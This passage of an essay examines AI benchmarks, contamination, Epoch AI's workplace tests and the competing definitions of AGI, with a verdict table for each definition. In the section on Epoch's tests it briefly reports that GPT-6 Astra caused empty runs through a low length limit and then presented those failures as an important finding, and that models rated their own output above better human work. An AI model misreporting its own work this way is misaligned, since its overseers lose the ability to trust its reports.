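In an adaptive test, each question depends on the previous answers. Adaptive tests need fewer questions, so fewer can leak, but they don't prevent practice on similar ones. They also rely on the assumption that anyone who can answer a hard question can answer the easier ones, which is often false for machines. If a model moved straight on to calculus after a few correct answers, the test might never reveal that the model can't count the letters in a word.

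A tester can estimate how much contamination matters by giving old and new questions to both people and models. If people find the two sets equally hard and a model scores 90% on the old set and 70% on the new one, the 20-point difference is probably due to the model's familiarity with the old questions.

The tester also needs to know which system took the test. *Claude's Benchmark Problems* (2026) reports that Claude Fable 5 refused some of the prompts that independent testers sent, or passed them to the weaker Claude Opus 4.8. On the ProgramBench benchmark, this fallback rate was 100%. When Opus 4.8 answers prompts sent to Fable 5, the score at least partly measures Opus 4.8.

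### From one test to another situation

People usually care about a test score because it helps them predict performance on other tasks. Reynolds uses the term "projectibility" for the question of whether evidence from some cases justifies a conclusion about others, an idea that comes from the philosopher Nelson Goodman. Every emerald examined so far is green, which supports the claim that all emeralds are green. But Goodman invented the word "grue" for things that are green if someone examines them before a certain date and blue otherwise. Until that date, every observation fits "all emeralds are grue" equally well, although the two claims imply different colors for emeralds that no one examines before then.

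Test scores can be ambiguous. If a model answers 90% of a set of legal questions correctly, it may be good at legal reasoning, or only at answering questions when it is given the relevant documents. Asking more questions of the same kind won't show which is true. To find out, a tester has to change the condition the score may depend on, for example by making the model find the documents itself.

Companies that sell legal research software have skipped this step. Some advertised their products as free of invented information because the software retrieves text from trusted databases. Reynolds cites a study by Magesh and colleagues in which two leading products gave answers containing invented information to more than 17% of queries.

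Reynolds mainly argues that two justified inferences don't automatically justify a third that combines them. For example, one study might find that systems with higher benchmark scores write fewer faulty legal memos, and another that lawyers who review the memos catch 90% of the faulty ones. Together, these findings wouldn't necessarily mean that the highest-scoring system will also have the fewest faulty memos after review.

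The conclusion can be false even if both studies are correct and use the same systems and the same memos. In Reynolds' example, weak systems mostly invent citations, which are easy to catch, while strong systems mostly leave out an important case, which is hard to notice. With invented numbers, each system writes 100 memos:

| Benchmark score | Faulty drafts | Expected after review | Actually left after review |
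|---|---|---|---|
| High | 10 | 1 | 5 |
| Low | 40 | 4 | 0 |

The lawyers catch 45 of the 50 faulty drafts, or 90%, but that includes all 40 from the weak system and only 5 of the 10 from the strong one. The inference would work only if the chance of catching a faulty draft didn't depend on the benchmark score of the system that wrote it, and neither study checked that.

A total score can hide changes in performance on individual questions. Reynolds reports that when researchers added irrelevant text to benchmark questions, the total typically changed by less than one percentage point, but scores on individual questions changed by nearly seven points on average. Some rose and others fell, so the changes largely cancelled out in the total.

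It is often easier to test the final use directly. In an example Reynolds invented, a law firm will accept a fault rate of up to 3%, and its lawyers check 200 finished memos for each of two kinds of request. They find one faulty memo about whether a clause is enforceable, which makes a true rate above 2.35% unlikely. Two faulty memos would have raised that limit to 3.11%, and the result would have been inconclusive. For requests about notice periods, they find 18 faulty memos, so the software fails. The firm can judge the software for both uses without deciding whether the model is good at legal reasoning in general.

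That approach doesn't help someone who wants to know whether a system is generally intelligent, since nobody can test every use. Chojecki offers a way around the problem. If similar tests always give similar scores, a large and varied enough panel of tests can guarantee a minimum score on all the others. Let L be the most that a score can change per unit of distance between tests, and let δ be the greatest distance from any possible test to the nearest one on the panel. If a system reaches the threshold for AGI on every test in the panel, its score on any other test is at least

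threshold − 2Lδ

When δ is 0.2, the system can fall short by at most 4 points if L is 10 points, but by up to 80 if L is 200, which makes the guarantee useless.

The theorem turns the dispute into a question about L, and the evidence so far isn't encouraging. GPT-5.6 scored more than 80 points lower on ARC's games than on its grid puzzles, though both are meant to require only core knowledge. The games and puzzles may be further apart than they look, but Chojecki's measure of distance depends partly on how scores on different tasks correlate, which testers can't know until systems have taken the test.

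### Two tied models at work

Epoch AI's *How close is AI to taking my job* compares benchmark scores with AI agents' results on work done by Epoch's own staff. The researcher Anson Ho gave agents three tasks that people had done there, and the agents failed all of them.

In October, Epoch expanded the experiment to six models and 11 tasks, from designing graphics to drafting short research articles (Mantell and Stewart, 2026, *The Epoch Brief*). *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) explains that graders used a list of requirements that an employee's work would have to meet. A score of 100% would mean that Epoch could hand the task over to the model. Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra both averaged 65%.

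A score of 65% doesn't mean that a model can do 65% of the job, because the requirements it meets may be the easy ones. In one pilot experiment, GPT-6 Astra set such a low limit on the length of answers that 22% of the runs returned nothing, then presented these failures as an important finding about the models it was testing. Epoch would have rejected or sent back the work on every task except basic chart-making if a person had submitted it. Epoch removed chart-making from the evaluation because Fable 5.1 usually produces an acceptable chart on the first try.

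In November, Hong tested six models. Two new ones, GPT-6.2 Astra and Claude Fable 5.2, were roughly tied at the top of Epoch's benchmark index, but Astra averaged 65% on the work tasks and Fable averaged 82%. The models rated their own output above better work by people, which is a good reason to have people do the grading.

How much weight the 17 points can bear depends on how consistent the difference was. Suppose the gap between the two models varied from task to task with a standard deviation of 25 points. Over 11 tasks, as in October, the average would have a standard error of

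25 / √11 ≈ 7.5 points

and a gap of 17 would be unlikely to be luck. With a standard deviation of 40 points, the standard error would be about 12, and luck would be a reasonable explanation.

Part of the gap may come from adding different abilities together. In *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*, Lee splits Epoch's index by subject for the previous pair of models. GPT-6 Astra scored 166 overall and Fable 5.1 scored 164. Astra scored 170 in mathematics but 164 in software engineering, where Fable scored 167. Two models with the same total can therefore suit different jobs.

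The two newer models come in the opposite order on GDPx, another test of professional work, which has 206 tasks from fields such as chip design, finance and law. *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx* (Kan, Megalaa and colleagues, 2026) ranks GPT-6.2 Astra first, though it describes the model as bad at software engineering. Fable 5.2 therefore seems better at the kind of work Epoch tests, judging by a small set of tasks, but not necessarily at work in general.

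### Judging tests by what they predict

Defenders of benchmarks can reply that this standard is too strict. Employers use mental tests because the scores predict job performance well enough to be useful, even though psychologists still disagree about what the general factor is. A test that correlates at 0.5 with later job performance accounts for only a quarter of the variance in performance. Among people with the same score, the standard deviation in performance is still 87% of that in the whole group. An index can therefore be useful even if two models with the same score perform differently at work.

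The reply is sound for anyone who only wants predictions, and there is some evidence that machines' test scores do predict other results. Zhu found that a model's average on other benchmarks predicts its results well on four benchmarks that imitate paid work. But because those four are also benchmarks, they may share the same weaknesses. *ARC-AGI-3* points out that scores on ARC-AGI-1 first rose sharply when reasoning models arrived, and that these models later made AI coding tools far more useful. That was a success for the test, but it is only one case.

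The Remote Labor Index provides a more independent check. It consists of real freelance projects, such as architecture and video animation, and human judges compare each result with a paid professional's work. According to the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*, the best agent matched the professional on 2.5% of projects when the index came out. Fable 5 has since reached 15.8%, Opus 4.8 8.3% and GPT-5.5 6.3%.

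Models' success at paid work has risen with their benchmark scores but is much lower. A reader commenting on Hong and colleagues' article pointed out that GPT-5 completed only 1.7% of the freelance projects while scoring 57% on the CHC-based test. Hendrycks and colleagues did not present their score as a forecast of automation, and a project fails if any important part is bad. Still, an employer who expected a model with 57% of an educated adult's abilities to do about half of an adult's work would have greatly overestimated it. Benchmarks seem better at predicting which of two models will complete more work than how much work either will complete.

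Better evidence would require many different models to take a test and then do the same sample of real work. Reynolds explains that testing one model on hundreds of jobs isn't enough, because the model's benchmark score is the same for every job and so can't predict which jobs it will fail. People should also take the test and do the work, since calling a model "human-level" assumes that people and models with the same score work to the same standard.

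Researchers would also have to repeat the study as new models come out. A twenty-year-old study of a hiring test can still be useful because people haven't changed much since, but a study of GPT-5 is poor evidence about GPT-6.2 Astra unless the link between test scores and performance at work has held from one release to the next.

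## Has any system reached general intelligence? The answer under each definition

On 3 September 2026 OpenAI launched GPT-6 Astra, and its president, Greg Brockman, welcomed reporters to "the AGI era". According to 虎嗅网's *GPT-6已经这么强，为什么我们还不肯叫它AGI？* (2026), a Chinese article on why people still won't call GPT-6 AGI, a reporter asked whether this was a formal declaration. Brockman answered that the term no longer had anything to do with OpenAI's agreement with Microsoft and had become more of a mission-level, even spiritual, concept. Elsewhere he said more directly, "For me personally, I do think we're there."

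Three days later Jensen Huang, the head of the chip company Nvidia, wrote "AGI has arrived". OpenAI's own chief scientist called for extreme caution on the same day, according to The Next Web's *Jensen Huang says AGI has arrived, and 400,000 more GPUs are coming* (2026). Huang had also said "We've achieved AGI" in March (Kahn, 2026, *Nvidia's Jensen Huang says 'We've achieved AGI.'*), five months before Astra came out.

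On 10 September the AGI Society, which runs a conference and a journal on the subject, replied that neither man had specified a definition, a test or a standard of evidence. In Stratechery's *An Interview with OpenAI President Greg Brockman About Astra and Alignment*, Brockman himself praised Turing for replacing an undefined question about intelligence with one that people could test.

Bauschard (2026), in *Did AGI Arrive Yesterday?*, reads Brockman more charitably, as making a claim about history. The first smartphone lacked most of the features of today's phones, but it still began the smartphone era. That may well be what Brockman meant, but nobody can check such a claim yet, because it depends on what follows Astra.

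### Astra and the proposed tests

AGI Society compared Astra's published results with tests that researchers have proposed since 1950, none of which is generally accepted. It found evidence of ability in several areas, including mathematics, computer use and unfamiliar games, and gaps in others. It could cite only results from earlier GPT models for the imitation game and for the Lovelace Test, in which a machine has to create something that its designers can't explain by how they built it.

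Some other proposals require a body. In Steve Wozniak's coffee test, a robot must make coffee in a stranger's house, and in the Robot Student Test, it must earn a university degree. OpenAI reported no results on physical tasks when it launched Astra.

The Society also warns against crediting one system with another's achievements. Within days of the two announcements, OpenAI disclosed a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow. An internal model more capable than Astra found the proof, and Astra formalised and checked it. Only the formalising and checking are evidence of Astra's abilities, though the proof is also evidence of what OpenAI can build.

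Toby Walsh, an AI researcher quoted by Information Age, thinks the "G" in AGI "probably means there will never be a single test".

### Ten tasks and a bet

Gary Marcus, a well-known critic of the AI industry, and Miles Brundage, a policy researcher who used to work at OpenAI, agreed on a more demanding standard. In December 2024 Marcus and Brundage, in *Where will AI be at the end of 2027?*, listed ten tasks at three levels of difficulty:

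- Four are within reach of ordinary adults. They are following a new film, understanding a new novel, writing short biographies and obituaries without made-up facts, and learning almost any new video game within hours.
- Two require an expert. They are writing persuasive legal briefs without invented cases, and producing more than 10,000 lines of bug-free code for someone who isn't a programmer.
- Four would stretch the most capable people alive. They are writing Pulitzer-calibre books, writing Oscar-calibre screenplays, making Nobel-calibre discoveries, and converting proofs from the mathematical literature into a form that a computer can check.

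If AI can do eight of the ten tasks by the end of 2027, Marcus will give $2,000 to charity. If it can't, Brundage will give $20,000. Brundage comes out ahead on average only if the chance of success is above 20/22, or about 91%. Ten separate systems wouldn't count, but developers may adapt a system to each task with modest resources, such as $1 million of computing and ten person-weeks of work.

A system that completed all six of the easier tasks would still need two of the four hardest to pass, so an AI that matched ordinary adults and experts at everything on the list would fail. Forrester's *AGI Has Arrived, But It’s Just Barely Competent* objects that several of the tasks describe superintelligence, and almost no human could pass. But Marcus and Brundage claim only that success would be strong evidence of generality, not that failure would rule it out.

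According to gleem in *On Progress Toward AGI*, Marcus wrote in September 2026 that, as far as he knew, no AI had succeeded at any of the ten tasks. The mathematical task may be the closest to being met. The bet suggests a threshold of converting 20 out of 20 papers from different areas, so Astra's work on Navier–Stokes isn't enough alone. Discoveries are harder to judge. VentureBeat's *AI is collapsing centuries of math and science research into days* (2026) describes ten days in November when AI systems helped prove the Riemann hypothesis and separate major classes of algebraic problems. Those results are clearly major discoveries, but the bet requires "little or no human involvement", and VentureBeat reports that people still set the agenda and supplied the initial strategies.

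### The verdict under each definition

The table applies the definitions from earlier sections to the best evidence available in December 2026. "Not yet measured" means nobody has published a result that would answer the question for current models.

| Definition | What it requires | Best evidence | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adaptation (Wang) | Adapting with too little knowledge and too few resources | Models work out unfamiliar games in fewer moves than the typical person who finishes them | Yes, to some degree |
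| Prediction and steering (Yudkowsky and Soares) | Predicting and steering events in a wide range of environments | Success in games and mathematics, but no way to count environments | Not yet measured |
| Prediction and benefit (Chen) | Predicting accurately and profiting from it | Separate results on prediction and on action, but no combined test | Not yet measured |
| Superhuman adaptable intelligence (Goldfeder and colleagues) | Learning to exceed people at anything they do, and to do useful things they can't | Fast learning in games, little evidence elsewhere | Not yet measured |
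| Universal intelligence (Legg and Hutter) | High reward across all computable environments, with no set threshold | No program can compute the score | Not yet measured |
| Skill-acquisition efficiency (ARC Prize) | Acquiring any skill a person can, as efficiently | 100% on ARC-AGI-3 with one harness, 81.2% at best with the standard one | Not yet measured beyond games |
| Imitation game (Turing) | Passing as human in typed conversation | Language models have passed some versions | Yes, in some versions |
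| Employment test (Nilsson) | Doing a large share of human jobs acceptably | Samples of tasks, but no count of whole jobs | Not yet measured |
| OpenAI's charter | Outperforming people at most economically valuable work | The best agent matched professionals on 15.8% of a set of freelance projects | No |
| Turing-AGI Test (Ng) | Learning and doing days of unseen work as well as a professional | Only related tests, such as Epoch AI's office tasks | Not yet measured |
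| Competent AGI (Morris and colleagues) | Matching the median skilled adult on most non-physical tasks | Older ratings, which put chatbots one level lower | Not yet measured |
| Ten abilities (Hendrycks and colleagues) | 100% in every domain | GPT-5 scored 57% in 2025 | No for GPT-5, not yet measured since |
| Ten faculties (Burnell and colleagues) | Beating the median adult in each | Only imaginary profiles | Not yet measured |
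| Generality metric (Hernández-Orallo and colleagues) | Solving every task up to some difficulty | Success falls gradually as tasks get longer | Not yet measured |
| General factor (Gignac) | Positive correlations between tests across many models | All 66 correlations were positive in 591 models | Yes, for models as a group |

The definitions in the three "yes" rows set low requirements, which a simple learning program, a chatbot or a group of weak models could meet.

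The evidence also comes from several models. GPT-6.2 Astra got the perfect score on the games, while Claude Fable 5 did best on the freelance projects. Even if the answer in every row were "yes", there might be no single system that met all the definitions.

### Where the verdicts conflict

Definitions based on learning and those based on work give the most sharply conflicting answers. Astra learned ARC's games in about half as many moves as a typical finisher, yet no AI agent comes close to doing most freelance projects as well as a professional. A game responds to every move, so a player usually discovers a wrong idea soon. A freelance client may say nothing until the work is finished, and the requirements may be unclear. 虎嗅网 describes a San Francisco shop run by an AI that fell behind on the rent, carelessly approved staff leave, and lost $62,000 in four months. Marcus (2026), in *Hot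 take on GPT-6 Astra*, expected the model to do best where answers are easy to check and to struggle with open-ended tasks.

Brockman's statement also conflicts with his own company's charter. In OpenAI's launch results, Astra scored 50.0% on the company's internal design tasks and 40.9% on its data science tasks. These scores aren't direct comparisons with people, but they fall far short of showing that Astra meets the charter's standard of outperforming people at most paid work.

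Lasting memory matters more under definitions based on breadth than under those based on learning speed. Forrester observes that Astra taught itself during each game but that "the learning dies with the run". This hardly affects a measure of how quickly a system grasps a new environment, but it matters a lot on the test by Hendrycks and colleagues, where long-term memory storage is a tenth of the score. However, OpenAI lets Astra keep notes and search its earlier work when it is programming, so the verdict may depend on whether notes count as memory.

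Whether a system has solved ARC-AGI-3 can depend on the harness. ARC Prize wrote in September that a future AGI should be able to solve it with the standard harness, which no model has done. Someone who counts saved reasoning as part of the system would say Astra has already solved the games.

Aguilera Briones ran a similar comparison on evidence from 2024 and 2025. He tested the claim that current systems are AGI because they outperform a well-educated adult at many cognitive tasks against several kinds of definition. Only a definition based on performance supported the claim. He attributes the claim's appeal to an unstated switch from an easy requirement, doing well at "many tasks", to the much harder one that "a well-educated adult" brings to mind, matching such a person at nearly everything.

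### Where to put the threshold

Some researchers think AGI arrived years ago. Blaise Agüera y Arcas of Google and Peter Norvig of Stanford argued in 2023 that it was already here. In Musser's *AI labs are claiming “AGI” is imminent*, Agüera y Arcas distinguishes generality from ability. A pocket calculator is superhuman but narrow, while the first large language models were general even though they were barely articulate. He thinks language is special because predicting text requires knowledge of the world and because there is no fixed limit to what people can ask a language model to do.

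This is a good argument for calling those models more general than any chess program. But the models of 2023 also accepted requests they couldn't fulfill, such as remembering the next day what someone had told them. If generality requires doing tasks at least passably, it depends partly on level of ability.

Others think no system has reached AGI yet. Joscha Bach, who helped found the field, says that a truly intelligent system would be more compact than a person and have read far less. Demis Hassabis reserves the term AGI for a system with the full range of human cognitive abilities. He has proposed training a system only on what people knew in 1911 and seeing whether it could derive general relativity, which Einstein completed in 1915.

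The 1911 test would avoid contamination because nobody had found the answer by then. It would be hard to run, though, because developers would have to remove every trace of later physics from the training data, including footnotes in modern editions of old books. They would also have much less text to train on, so a failure might only show that the system had too little training data. A pass would need careful interpretation too, because by 1911 Einstein had already published the idea that gravity bends light. A tester who asked for a new theory of gravity would also be supplying the question, and coming up with that question was part of Einstein's achievement.

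Almost no physicist alive in 1911 could have passed this test. It therefore suits a definition that includes the highest human achievements, as Hassabis's does, but it would be much too strict for one based on an ordinary educated adult.

Shane Legg treats AGI as a matter of degree. He uses "Minimal AGI" for a system that can do the kinds of thinking people typically can, and "full AGI" for one that can also match exceptional people. In November 2026 he put the chance of Minimal AGI before 2028 at over 50%, with a provisional estimate of 65%. Legg and Hassabis could therefore agree about what machines can do, even though Legg expects Minimal AGI within about a year and Hassabis's test remains far off.

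*Do we already have AGI?*, by the writer Benjamin Todd, applied four prominent definitions in early 2026 and concluded that no system met any of them. Some of its evidence has aged, such as models' frequent failures at simple web navigation, and Todd admits in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (2026) that his own forecasts were too slow. He would prefer to stop using the term "AGI" where possible and instead name the ability that matters, such as automating AI research or doing most remote work at the same cost as a skilled person. That advice doesn't depend on the dated evidence. Companies can do without the term too. According to 虎嗅网, OpenAI and Microsoft have replaced a contract clause that depended on reaching AGI with a fixed period.

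Todd also gives the best reason for keeping a term for human-level ability. A system with narrower abilities than people is a tool that makes them more productive, while one that can do almost everything people do is more like an addition to the workforce, with very different effects on the economy. A list of separate abilities could leave out that change. For contracts and laws, though, the precise terms are better, because someone has to determine whether a condition has been met.

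### Was the concept always empty?

The conflicting verdicts could suggest that "AGI" never had a shared meaning. When machines were far from every threshold, people could use the term without noticing that they meant different things by it. Now that some systems are close, the definitions give different answers.

But many useful words have unclear boundaries. People disagree about whether a 17-year-old is an adult, and the legal age of adulthood varies between countries. No one concludes that "adult" is meaningless, because everyone agrees that toddlers aren't adults and forty-year-olds are. "General intelligence" also has clear cases. GPT-6 Astra ranks above GPT-4, and GPT-4 above a pocket calculator, whether we compare learning speed, skill at paid work or breadth of ability.

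This reply supports the concept of general intelligence but not a threshold for it. Adulthood depends mostly on age, so people who disagree about where it begins still put everyone in the same order. General intelligence depends on several quantities, so some pairs of systems can't be ranked, as Wang warned. GPT-6.2 Astra and Claude Fable 5.2 may be such a pair, because which one ranks higher depends on the harness and the kind of work.

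Better tests might not end the argument. Aguilera Briones compares "intelligence" to what the philosopher W. B. Gallie called essentially contested concepts, which people dispute endlessly because they use the words to praise as well as to describe. He doesn't claim that the comparison fits perfectly, but because of it he expects that evidence about what systems can do won't settle the matter alone. The reaction to Astra fits that prediction, since Brockman and ARC Prize drew different conclusions from the same game results on the same day.

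虎嗅网 goes further and concludes from the dispute that AGI can't have arrived, because no one would argue about a system that had really reached it. By that standard, a single determined critic could keep any system from ever counting as AGI. For instance, Bach's objection that models read too much would still apply to a model with a perfect score on every test in the table.

### Declaring the test first

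In June 2026, Aguilera Briones proposed a procedure instead of another definition. Anyone who claims that a system has reached AGI would first declare their definition, whom they are comparing the system with, and their test. Others could then check the claim without agreeing that the definition is right.

A declaration for Astra might have read: "By ARC Prize's measure of action efficiency, on 96% of levels GPT-6 Astra, with a harness that preserves its reasoning, used fewer moves than the median person who finished the level." That result is true and impressive, but it doesn't measure most human skills, and listeners would have seen at once how far it was from "the AGI era".

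Speakers could still choose a definition that their product already meets. Aguilera Briones therefore adds an audit of who wrote the definition, who gains from it, who certifies the result, which outsiders can verify it, and who may revise it. He would treat a definition whose author profits from it with the same suspicion as a safety standard written by the company it regulates, though he doesn't think the profit makes the definition wrong. Roytburg (2026), in *AGI is here, Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang has declared*, reports that Marcus questioned Huang's financial incentive. Nvidia sells the chips that a rush towards AGI would require.

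Forrester, a consultancy, followed better practice than either executive by declaring its criteria in advance. In August 2025 it described a first stage called "competent AGI", and in September 2026 it announced that Astra had just reached it. But Forrester both wrote the criteria and judged the result, and it sells advice about what to do next. Its first stage also requires only that a system work "within a specific domain under close supervision", which would count as narrow under most other definitions.

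The audit has not yet been validated. Aguilera Briones chose the definitions and scored them alone, and he says other people need to apply the framework first.

Forecasters need to declare a definition as much as companies do. *AGI 2027 예측은 채점될까* (Lee, 2026), a Korean article about whether anyone will be able to grade such forecasts, uses investor Nathan Benaich's *State of AI Report* as its main example. The report grades its own predictions each year, but its latest list ends with "AGI 2027" and no definition. A panel of experts and skilled forecasters surveyed in spring 2026 did have a definition, which required a system to beat the top tenth of experts at 90% of non-physical tasks for no more than five times what a person would cost. The panel's median date was 2050. That forecast and Legg's 65% chance before 2028 could both turn out to be right, because Legg is forecasting a system that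 can do what people typically can, while the panel is forecasting one that outperforms most experts at an affordable price.
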